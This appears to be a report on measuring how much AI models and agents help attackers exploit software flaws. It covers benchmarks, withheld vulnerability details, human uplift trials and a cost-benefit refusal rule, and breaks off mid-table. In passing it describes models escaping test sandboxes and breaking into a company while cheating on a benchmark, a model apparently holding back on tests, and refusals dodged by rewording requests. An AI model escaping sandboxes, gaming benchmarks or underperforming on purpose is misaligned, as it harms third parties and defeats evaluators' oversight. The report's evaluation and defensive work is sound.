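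*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of how agents perform with and without a vulnerability description. The test set was 15 publicly known flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. An agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of them when given the CVE description and 7 per cent without it. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and the ordinary vulnerability scanners tested exploited none. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

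The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws with the description and one without it. The gap is too big to be chance, but the individual rates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 60 to 98 per cent with the description and almost zero to 32 per cent without it. The agent could also search the web, so a description may have helped it find an exploit that somebody else had written.

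A year later, *CVE-Bench* (2025) repeated the comparison on web applications and found a smaller gap. Agents exploited up to 13 per cent of the vulnerabilities without the description and up to 25 per cent with it. One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the description when it had five attempts, because it found and exploited easier flaws than the ones described. A real attacker could use any flaw that works, but if an evaluator counts every break-in as a success, the difference between the two results no longer measures how much the description helps. She should record both whether the model got in and whether it used the intended flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026) uses a second AI model to read each attempt and check whether the first model used the intended flaw and whether it only reproduced a known public exploit.

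*CyberGym* (2025) turned the comparison into a standard series of levels, which later tests have copied. The model gets the vulnerable code at every level. The next level adds a description of the flaw, the one after adds a record of what the program was doing when it crashed, and the last adds the fix. The model succeeds if its input crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. This shows that the model triggered the right flaw, but not that it could take over the computer.

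### Newer tests

In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write proofs of concept for 100 flaws in open-source web applications. The tests followed the order in which information about a flaw becomes public.

| Information and help | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
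| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the full files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| Relevant functions from elsewhere in the program added | 38% | 54% |
| Better prompts, worked examples and feedback added | 68% | 72% |

The two models did equally well with only a description, but DeepSeek-R1 benefited more from the patch. The most important result is that, in the last two rows, extra functions from public code and better prompts that contained no secrets together doubled DeepSeek-R1's success rate and more than tripled GPT-4o's. An evaluator who stopped at the third row would have concluded that most of these flaws were safe from the models, when the models mainly needed better help with information that was already public.

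In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built such help into a system called CVE-GENIE. Separate AI agents collect the public information, install the vulnerable software, write an exploit and write a program to check it, while other agents criticise their work. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. A single agent with the same tools, tested on a smaller set of 15 flaws, reproduced none.

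CVE-GENIE had reproduced those 15 flaws in every run with the full public record. Ullah and colleagues then took information away, allowing up to three runs per flaw. CVE-GENIE reproduced 10 without the patch, 11 without the security advisory and any proof of concept in it, and 9 with only the CVE description. Withholding information therefore protected about a third of these flaws. It would probably have protected a larger share of harder ones, since the team chose these because they were easy for the system.

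A patch can give away more than its author intended. In one case, the developer of a Python library fixed a flaw and added a test to make sure it didn't come back. Without the advisory, CVE-GENIE worked out the exploit from that test in nine minutes for $0.67. With only the description, it took two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50. Withholding the other details made the attack about seven times more expensive, but it was still very cheap.

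Attackers can't always read source code. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on compiled programs, the form in which most users get software. The agents got the vulnerable and patched versions of programs from 53 open-source projects, but not the source code or a description of the flaw. Each of the 100 tasks had two goals: to trigger the flaw and to break into a server running the program.

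| Agent and model | Triggered the flaw | Broke in | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 |

To see how much the patch helped, the team tested Codex on 20 tasks with and without it. Codex triggered 18 of the flaws with the patch and 11 without it, and broke in 5 times with the patch and twice without it. The increase in break-ins could easily be luck. In a separate set of repeated runs on 20 tasks, Codex had the patch and broke in on 11.7 per cent of single attempts, hardly more than the 10 per cent it managed without the patch.

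The agents' logs are better evidence that patches help. Wijayadi and colleagues read the logs of all 26 successful break-ins in the main test. In 17, differences between the two versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In seven others, the patch influenced the search less directly. For example, Codex sometimes decided that the patched flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for another one.

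Giving the models a description of the flaw as well as the two versions made little difference. On 50 tasks, the description raised Kimi's rate of triggering the flaw from 64 to 70 per cent, but Codex's fell from 90 to 86 per cent. Fang and colleagues had found that a description raised the success rate of an agent that otherwise knew nothing about the flaw by 80 percentage points. The models and flaws differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the smaller effect here is what we'd expect if a capable model can get most of an advisory's contents from the patch.

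### What can distort the results

Most of these tests use old flaws, so a model may have seen the answer in training. It would then succeed with very little information, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that withholding details doesn't protect anyone. A flaw's CVE number contains no technical information, so a model that does better when it gets only that number may be recalling the answer. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the number at a separate level, so its design could detect this.

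To avoid testing a model on answers it saw in training, evaluators usually test only flaws disclosed after its training data ends. The 841 flaws in CVE-GENIE were disclosed between June 2024 and May 2025, and the training data of its two models ended in May 2024. But Ullah and colleagues published their CVE-GENIE exploits, so newer models may have trained on them. Even a model whose training data ends before a flaw is disclosed may have seen the fix, which can appear in public code long before the announcement.

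Comparing a model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff gives a rough estimate of how much memory contributes, although the newer flaws may be harder. An older model, trained before any of the flaws were disclosed, can serve as a control. Suppose the tested model succeeds on 60 per cent of the earlier flaws and 45 per cent of the later ones, while the older model succeeds on 40 and 35 per cent. The older model's 5-point drop suggests that the later flaws are harder, so about 10 points of the tested model's 15-point drop may come from memory.

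Researchers can also disguise old flaws. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of how well agents repair software, transplants historical flaws so that a memorised patch is less useful. Wijayadi and colleagues recompiled their programs and removed the function names. They saw no sign of memorised flaws in the attempts they inspected, though a model's output may not show that it relied on memory.

The choice of flaws can make models look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues drew flaws at random, one from each of five types per round, and kept those they could reproduce themselves. After 35 rounds they had kept 31 cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, but only 12 file-upload flaws. In total, they discarded about 75 of the 175 flaws they drew. If DeepSeek-R1 would have failed on all the discarded flaws, its success rate would fall from 34 per cent to 19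 per cent.

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with 744 candidate vulnerabilities, cut them to 224 by removing every project larger than 30 megabytes, and ended up with 80. Removing large projects made the experiment manageable, but a missing hint should matter most in large programs. Evaluators should publish how many vulnerabilities they dropped and why. It also helps to report how hard the remaining ones are for people. *PACEbench* (2025) lists the share of human practitioners who solved each challenge, which ranges from 30 to 86 per cent.

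A small budget can make a model look less capable than it is. Ullah and colleagues stopped each attempt after $5 or 45 minutes, and 198 of the 413 failures hit one of these limits. In CyberBinGym, Codex triggered 6 of 20 flaws without extended reasoning, at $2.33 a task, and 18 with maximum reasoning, at $31.42. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised its break-in rate on 20 tasks from 11.7 to 25 per cent. Patient attackers will try more than once, so a single low-budget attempt is weak evidence of what they could do.

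Tests with the same step limit can still differ in cost. Codex cost less per task when it had the patch, but the agents in CVE-Bench cost more when they had the description, because they investigated more deeply. Evaluators should plot success against dollars spent at each level of information. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result reflects the budget as much as the model's ability.

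When a model refuses, a careless evaluator may record that it can't do the task. In early tests with simple prompts, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 refused about 40 per cent of exploit requests and GPT-5 more than 82 per cent. In their main comparison, GPT-5 scored 4.1 out of 26 on flaws that let an attacker run code, below a small Qwen model with 6.6. The later GPT-5.2 scored 16.1. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 knew less about exploits than the small model, so it was probably holding back. (Another AI model gave these scores without running the exploits, so they are weak evidence of ability anyway.)

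Refusals can also hide the effect of giving a model more information. Suppose a model succeeds half the time when it tries, but refuses 20 per cent of requests that contain only a description and 60 per cent of those that contain a working trigger. Its measured success would drop from 40 to 20 per cent when it was given the trigger. Wijayadi and colleagues avoided this by testing with safeguards disabled, under programmes that give trusted researchers access. A developer deciding what its product should refuse needs results both with and without safeguards. The difference may be small for some models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits in tests by the American and British governments.

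Finally, laboratory targets are often easier than real ones. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had broken into, with standard protections against memory attacks added. Codex still triggered 15 of the flaws but broke in only twice. The protections caused only part of this drop, because Codex often fails to repeat its own successes and the test had technical faults. Still, an evaluator who leaves out ordinary defences will overstate the danger of a leaked trigger.

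Attacking a real target also requires information about that target. Agents in the study by Liu and colleagues did more than a third worse when they had incomplete login details. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the information an agent may or may not receive includes a map of the victim's internal network. No disclosure rule covers passwords and network maps, but keeping them secret can protect a server as well as keeping a trigger secret.

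### How much depends on stored knowledge

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model trained without material about cyberattacks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) says the company removed this material from the model's training text and practice exercises but kept general programming. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real flaws.

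| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. The released version still kept 83 per cent of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of that improvement must have come from something else, presumably better general programming and reasoning. All four scores correspond exactly to solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. If the test really had 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the material was removed, which could be chance.

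Stored knowledge may still matter. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, both versions inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to new situations, so it had learned a good deal. Removing attack material before training began might have a much larger effect.

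Moonshot also removed facts and practice together, so its result can't show which one mattered. An evaluator could separate their effects by testing both versions at several levels of information. Suppose the released version scores 20 points lower when both get only a description. If the gap disappears when both get full details, the released version mainly lacked facts, but if the gap stays at 20 points, it lacked skill.

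The distinction matters for withheld details because no training data should contain the trigger for a flaw that is still under embargo, so a model has to work it out. Removing old exploits from the training data protects an embargo only if it makes the model worse at working things out, and according to Moonshot's figures, it didn't make the model much worse.

### Testing on embargoed flaws

Flaws under embargo are the best material for these tests, since no model can have been trained on them unless they have leaked. Heldt and colleagues ran such tests with flaws they had reported themselves. But the evaluator becomes one more person who knows the details, and her test creates new copies of them.

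A researcher who wants to give a model unpublished details of a vulnerability first needs permission from the finder and the vendor. If she uses a hosted model, her prompts go to the developer's servers, where staff may be able to read them and the company may keep them or use them for training. She can avoid this by running an open-weight model on her own computers. For a closed model, she needs a written agreement about who can see the records and when the developer will delete them.

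The test computers should have no connection to the internet, because models have recently escaped from tests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A few weeks later, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had reached the internet through a configuration mistake in a British test. If either model had had access to an embargoed trigger, it could have leaked it.

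CyberBinGym takes some useful precautions by running the victim on a separate internal network, switching off web search and sending all outside traffic through a single checkpoint. But the checkpoint allows connections to public software repositories, which could give an agent a newer version of the program it is attacking. For embargoed flaws, the evaluator should install everything beforehand and block those connections.

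She should keep the sessions with full details separate from those with only the code or a hint, so that no details carry over. She can run the test again with the patch on the day the vendor releases it, and later with the advisory added, which gives her results for the same flaw at every stage of disclosure. If the model finds another undisclosed flaw, as Codex did, she should report it to the vendor.

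| Stage | What she can publish | What she should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | The number of flaws, the levels of information and the overall success rate | Product names, hints, results for each flaw, transcripts |
| After the fix | Product names and results for each flaw | Triggers, exploits, transcripts |
| When most systems have the fix | The hints and edited transcripts | Working exploits, if important systems are still vulnerable |

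Even an overall success rate can reveal too much. Suppose everyone knows that an evaluator tests only PHP. If she reports that a model found three out of four embargoed flaws, attackers learn that PHP has at least three unfixed flaws that a model can find. She should combine results from many vendors or delay publishing until the fixes are out.

Nobody outside can check her results until the vulnerability is fixed, but she can show later that she didn't change them. Before the fix, she can publish a hash of the complete record, as Anthropic did with its unreleased reports, and release the record afterwards. She should add a long random string to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, if the record is short, an attacker could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash.

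## Running trials with human participants

A model that can exploit a flaw by itself may still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. To measure uplift directly, an evaluator has to watch people attempt an attack with and without the model. The evaluator randomly assigns volunteers to groups, called arms, that have different resources, and compares how many in each arm succeed. If volunteers chose their own arm, the best hackers might all pick the one with the AI, and the evaluator couldn't separate the AI's effect from the effect of their skill.

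### The RAND trial

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND is the most relevant to hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned it to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

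Half the participants could use AI: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the main result is the 18-point gain for novices on the easiest one, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to conclude from this that the uplift was small. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 30 per cent of those without AI finished. The 95 per cent confidence interval around an 18-point gain would then run from −3 to 39 points. A trial of that size would detect a real 18-point gain less than four times in ten.

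The trial's speed figures can also mislead because they leave out everyone who didn't finish. Suppose that without AI, only the best three of ten novices finish, each in four hours. With AI, the same three finish in two hours each, and three weaker novices finish in seven. The average time rises from 4 to 4.5 hours, although AI helped all six. Comparing the share of each group that has finished by each hour is safer because it also counts people who ran out of time.

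### What the trial shows about withheld details

The RAND trial varied access to AI but did not test the effect of giving people extra details about a flaw, so its results only hint at that effect. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain, and a secret trigger is not much use to someone stuck that early.

RAND's summary doesn't specify whether the control groups, which had no access to AI, could search the web. The 18 points are what chatbots added to a search engine only if those groups could. Otherwise, a search engine alone might have supplied some of the gain.

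The models are also outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The team used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. One model saved time by building on another model's earlier work on the target, so evaluators should reset the target between attempts.

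No novices took part in the retest, and some novices might struggle to install the agent. But if nearly everyone with an agent can now finish these challenges, repeating the trial would mostly measure how well the control group does. A new trial needs harder tasks. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can notice an attack and respond, though they warn that this costs much more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill.

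### Arms that separate the questions

An evaluator could run a trial with four arms to find out what secrecy protects. The success rates here are invented and apply to novices attacking one test server.

| Arm | What participants can use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Web search and ordinary hacking tools | 10% |
| Free model | The same, plus an open-weight model | 30% |
| Tested model | Web search, ordinary tools and the model under test | 48% |
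| Document | Web search, ordinary tools and the withheld document | 15% |

The 20-point gap between the web and free-model arms is the uplift already available to anyone who downloads the free model. For these novices, the tested model's uplift is 18 points over the free model, which is today's baseline, and 38 points over web search alone.

The document raises success by only 5 points for novices without AI, so keeping it secret makes little difference to them. Secrecy could matter much more when novices have AI. To test this, the evaluator needs a fifth arm with both the tested model and the document. If 75 per cent succeed in that arm, the document raises success by 27 points for novices who have the model. Without the fifth arm, she might conclude that publishing the document is nearly harmless.

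Similar success rates in the tested-model and document arms wouldn't prove that the model had revealed the withheld detail. The model might have helped participants write code or find another way in. The evaluator has to read the session logs to see whether the successful participants ever learned the detail.

Real attackers can use several models at once, so participants who get the tested model should probably get the free one too. Otherwise the trial measures the effect of replacing the free model with the tested one.

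The web arm needs controls to keep out AI answers, which search engines now include. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had the control group use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. One of their tasks also shows why the document needs its own arm. They gave novices the key published paper whether or not they had AI, and thought this had probably reduced the measured uplift, because nobody had to find the paper.

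### Secrets that are safe to hand out

A trial can't give participants in the document arm details of a flaw that is still under embargo, because any one of them could leak it. An evaluator who tests a model on such a flaw can delete the session afterwards, but a hundred volunteers would remember what they read. A sensible vendor would not agree to the trial.

She could write a small server like Larkfield's, plant a flaw in it, and produce a realistic advisory, patch and private bug report. The answer wouldn't be on any website or in any model's training data. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to exploit than a natural one, so she should first ask experts who haven't seen the answer to try exploiting it.

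The alternative is an expired secret, a real detail that somebody once withheld and has since published. This is more realistic than an invented flaw, but participants in the web arm may find it online. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data early on one of those benchmarks. To prevent this, the evaluator would need a saved copy of the web from before publication and models whose training data ended before then, which rules out many current models unless the secret expired recently. She could use invented flaws for the main trial and add one or two expired secrets to see whether the results are similar.

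### How many people it takes

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ at the 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For the rise from 30 to 48 per cent between the free-model and tested-model arms, that is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.0324, or about 111. Four arms and two skill tiers would take 888 participants. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind. The median study they discussed had 110 participants in total.

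The same formula gives very different numbers for other comparisons.

| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model against free model | 48% and 30% | 111 |
| The same, after the free model improves | 48% and 40% | 600 |
| Document against web | 15% and 10% | 680 |
| Tested model with and without the document | 75% and 48% | 47 |

The third row is a reason to include the fifth arm. A trial needs about 680 people per arm to show that the document barely helps people without AI, and 47 to show that it greatly helps people with AI.

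Some claims need even larger trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the number of people needed in each arm from 111 to about 190. To show that novices gain more than technical participants, an evaluator needs about 430 people in each arm of each tier if novices go from 30 to 48 per cent and technical participants from 60 to 65. RAND had far fewer, and its team called the evidence of higher uplift among novices limited.

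An evaluator can recruit fewer people by giving each participant several flaws to attack. One person's attempts aren't independent, because a good hacker tends to do well on all of them. If each person attempts three flaws and the correlation between a person's results is 0.3, about 60 people per arm give as much information as 111 people attempting one each. Using several flaws also makes the result depend less on any one flaw. But a participant who has attacked a flaw in the document arm can't attack the same flaw in the web arm, because they already know the withheld details.

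Cheating by the control group raises the number of participants needed again. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects more cheating than in drug trials, where patients can't easily get the drug elsewhere. If a fifth of the free-model arm secretly uses the tested model, the measured difference shrinks from 18 points to about 14, and the evaluator needs about 180 people per arm to detect it. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to cheating without a penalty. Paying participants for success makes them try harder but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

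### Setting the threshold beforehand

A trial about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is a useful example of how to decide what counts as "material" uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional attacks, which experts then scored. One group used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with an AI model on the second. The other two groups took part for one day, one with only the search engine and the other with the model from the start.

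The team decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the improvement on some measure was statistically significant, after correcting for the number of measures tested, and was at least 10 per cent of that measure's range. Both conditions had to hold when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the radiological domain met this rule, even though experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four domains. Good answers from a model therefore don't guarantee that people using it will do materially better.

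Several parts of this design would work for hacking. The team set a minimum and maximum level of expertise for participants, tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, and didn't tell the graders who had used AI. The plan scores don't transfer. Experts had to guess whether the CBRN plans would work because nobody could carry them out, whereas a hacking trial can let participants attack a test server and see whether they get in.

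Evaluators shouldn't copy the revision test unchanged either. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. In a hacking trial, the evaluator could bring back everyone who failed with web search alone, give half of them the model, and let the other half continue without it.

When the outcome is a success rate, a threshold of 10 per cent of the range is 10 percentage points. With 111 people per arm, a real rise from 30 to 40 per cent would be statistically significant only about a third of the time, so a model that reaches the threshold would usually pass under a rule like Gupta and colleagues'. A fairer rule would add a third verdict, "inconclusive", and clear a model only when the whole confidence interval lies below 10 points. If the model adds nothing, a trial needs about 330 people per arm to have an 80 per cent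 chance of clearing it.

Amazon has put far more human testing into CBRN risks than into hacking. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a CBRN study with nearly 800 participants. For hacking, Amazon relied on automated benchmarks and manual testing by expert red teams. It concluded that the model gave moderately skilled attackers no material uplift, but it didn't report a randomised trial with people at that skill level.

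### What to record

Recording the last stage each participant reached, as well as whether they finished, shows where they got stuck and whether AI moved them further. This is especially useful when nearly everybody fails, as on RAND's harder chains. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, with 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't significant, probably because there were only eight tasks.

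Some steps matter more than others, though. Moving from the second step to the third may take a standard scan, while moving from the fifth to the sixth may take a working exploit. Before the trial, the evaluator should identify the step that requires the withheld detail, and afterward report how many participants in each arm complete it.

The researcher should also measure how well participants use AI. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI might show little uplift, but could succeed after six months of learning about it. She could give everyone a short test of AI skills, balance the arms by score, and offer basic training. Training everyone makes the arms easier to compare, but the result then applies to trained users.

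Even people with AI experience may not get the most out of a model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them. A hacking trial should therefore include a few runs in which the model attempts the task alone. If it does much better than the people using it, uplift may rise above the measured level as users learn to trust the model or start using agents.

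Complete logs keep a trial useful for longer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes a review of transcripts from a 2025 biology trial, which found that the models had often given participants wrong advice. Models from 2026 did better. An evaluator could likewise give each new model the questions logged in a hacking trial. If the answers improved, the trial's result would probably be out of date, although this wouldn't show what people would do with the better answers.

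### Refusals and changing models

Half of the participants in RAND's AI group encountered refusals. Of those, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their 2025 safeguards. In Zhang and colleagues' biology trial, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards, so evaluators can't assume that refusals reduce uplift by the same amount in every trial.

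The evaluator should keep participants in the analysis even if the AI refused some of their requests. Someone who gets far enough to ask for a working exploit is more likely to be refused than someone stuck at the start, so excluding those who were refused would remove some of the best participants, and only from the AI arm. As in tests of models alone, she also needs results with the safeguards off, which requires adding another arm to the trial.

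Developers can change a model or its safeguards in the middle of a trial. An expert planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing far more often, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. RAND's trial ran for about five months, long enough for this to matter. The best protection is an agreement with the developer to keep one version available throughout. Without one, the evaluator can run all the arms at the same time, so that a change doesn't affect one arm more than another because it ran later. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because the evaluator can keep a copy.

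The free-model arm also goes out of date as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that this takes four to seven months on hacking tasks. RAND published its results in May 2026, about nine months after the models it tested came out in August 2025. With a similar delay, an 18-point advantage over the free model in a trial may disappear before the results are published.

### How far volunteers resemble attackers

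Researchers can't recruit a random sample of criminals, so students and professionals stand in for attackers. Paskov and colleagues point out that these participants have different motives, incentives and constraints. Some of these differences make a trial understate what attackers can do. A volunteer stops after eight hours, but a criminal can come back the next day, ask a friend or choose an easier target. But volunteers don't risk arrest, so they may try things that a cautious criminal wouldn't.

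Motivation can also distort the uplift itself. Aguirre and colleagues think AI may have helped novices partly by encouraging them to continue. A criminal who expects to make money from the attack might continue without that encouragement, so that part of the uplift may not apply to him. Because participants know whether they have AI, those without it may also give up sooner. The evaluator can't hide which group participants are in, but she can record when each person stopped trying and ask why.

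Researchers can better approximate real attackers by recruiting several kinds of people, such as students who have never hacked anything, system administrators and professional penetration testers, and reporting each group's results separately. They should describe participants by their skills, since a job title may be a poor guide to whether someone can read a patch. To study patient attackers, researchers could pay some participants to continue for a week.

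Even with suitable volunteers, a trial tests only a few attack paths. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one doesn't rule it out on the others.

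## Turning measured uplift into a refusal policy

A developer needs to know more than the uplift to decide which requests a model should refuse. A large uplift may do little harm if hardly anyone still runs the flawed software, while a small one may do a lot if the target is a water supply. Refusals also do harm, mostly to the people trying to protect these systems.

### Weighing harm against benefit

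For one kind of request, such as writing an exploit for a particular flaw, the developer can compare the harm an answer would do with its benefit to defenders. The model should answer when

D × G > M × U × V × L.

D is the number of defenders who ask in a week, and G is what each gains from an answer. M is the number of attackers who ask, U is the uplift, V is the share of systems still exposed, and L is the loss from a successful attack.

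The invented mail-server flaw shows how the answer can change. The novice's uplift, U, was 0.30 three days after the patch and 0.07 on day 60, by which time somebody had published a reliable exploit. If the unpatched share, V, halves every 87 days, it is 0.98 on day 3 and 0.62 on day 60. Multiplying U by V gives a harm weight of about 0.30 on day 3 and 0.04 on day 60. Most of the fall comes from the published exploit, since patching alone would have reduced the weight only to about 0.19.

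Suppose 1,000 people a week ask for the exploit and ten of them are attackers. A successful attack costs the victim $50,000. On day 3 each defender gains $100 from being able to test the patch, but by day 60 the gain is only $40, because defenders can use the published exploit too.

| | Day 3 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm weight (U × V) | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Expected harm | $148,000 | $22,000 |
| Benefit to defenders | $99,000 | $40,000 |
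| Decision | Refuse | Answer |

A developer has to measure how much a model helps defenders against what they could do without it, just as for attackers. A developer who subtracts this baseline only for attackers will overestimate the model's net benefit and answer too many requests.

The decision also depends heavily on the share of requests that come from attackers. With these figures, the model should refuse on day 3 if more than about one request in 150 comes from an attacker, and on day 60 if more than one in 56 does. A developer is unlikely to know the share that precisely.

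The loss L has to cover everything an attacker does with the answer, which may include a thousand break-ins with one exploit. Attackers who can scan the internet for unpatched servers won't waste attempts on patched ones, so for them V stays close to 1 until unpatched servers become hard to find. Setting V to 1 on day 60 raises the expected harm to about $36,000, which is still just below the benefit.

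Refusing can do more harm than answering if attackers can easily get around the refusal. If half the attackers get their answer by rephrasing the request, refusing on day 3 prevents only $74,000 of harm, but defenders still lose $99,000 if they give up when refused.

### Scoring requests by their content

A developer can't run a trial for every request, so it has to estimate these quantities from the request itself. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026), from the security company Irregular, offers a way to do this by scoring each request on five dimensions.

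| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest and highest scores | Nearest part of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none; nearly all | U |
| Offensive Risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | Negligible; catastrophic | L |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise shown in the answer | Non-expert; expert with 10 or more years' experience | U |
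| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential | G |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often defenders make such requests | Almost never; routinely | D, with a hint about M |

To develop the dimensions, experts wrote requests and labelled them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs with identical labels that a reasonable policy might treat differently, and changed the dimensions to separate them. Ignoring the stated purpose matters because people can lie about it. Three leading models refused to steal credentials from cloud storage and delete the logs when the request began with an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the introduction was removed.

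Linder and colleagues give three example decision trees but don't recommend a particular policy. The strictest tree allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, which they say would block many legitimate requests. They also warn that scoring requests one at a time can miss an attacker who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

None of the five dimensions records the date, although an expert could allow for patching when judging risk. The Technical Complexity dimension is a more serious problem when somebody is withholding details. Linder and colleagues reason that simple requests may add little to what a user could find with an internet search, which is true of running a virus scan. But the input that triggers Larkfield's flaw might be one short line of text that a novice could copy without understanding. No search would find that line during the embargo,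 and an answer containing it could still score as non-expert.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple answer** | A default password printed in a manual: low complexity, low uplift | The trigger for an embargoed flaw: low complexity, high uplift |
| **Complex answer** | A famous exploit included in a free tool: high complexity, low uplift | A new chain of exploits: high complexity, high uplift |

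Complexity is a good guide to uplift in only two of the four cells. An expert might rate the embargoed trigger as complex if the model had to discover it, but a model that had memorised it from a leaked report would give the same answer.

Linder and colleagues suggest extending the measure to "Technical Complexity Uplift", the gap between the user's ability and the expertise in the answer. This would help with the famous exploit but not with the trigger, because a reverse engineer with ten years' experience may have all the expertise he needs and still lack one fact. A separate availability score would fix this by recording the effort and money a given attacker would need to get the same information elsewhere on that date. A route-by-route baseline estimates this.

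### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5 take availability into account for only some requests. Classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's use, sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
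| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, high-uplift vulnerability finding | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
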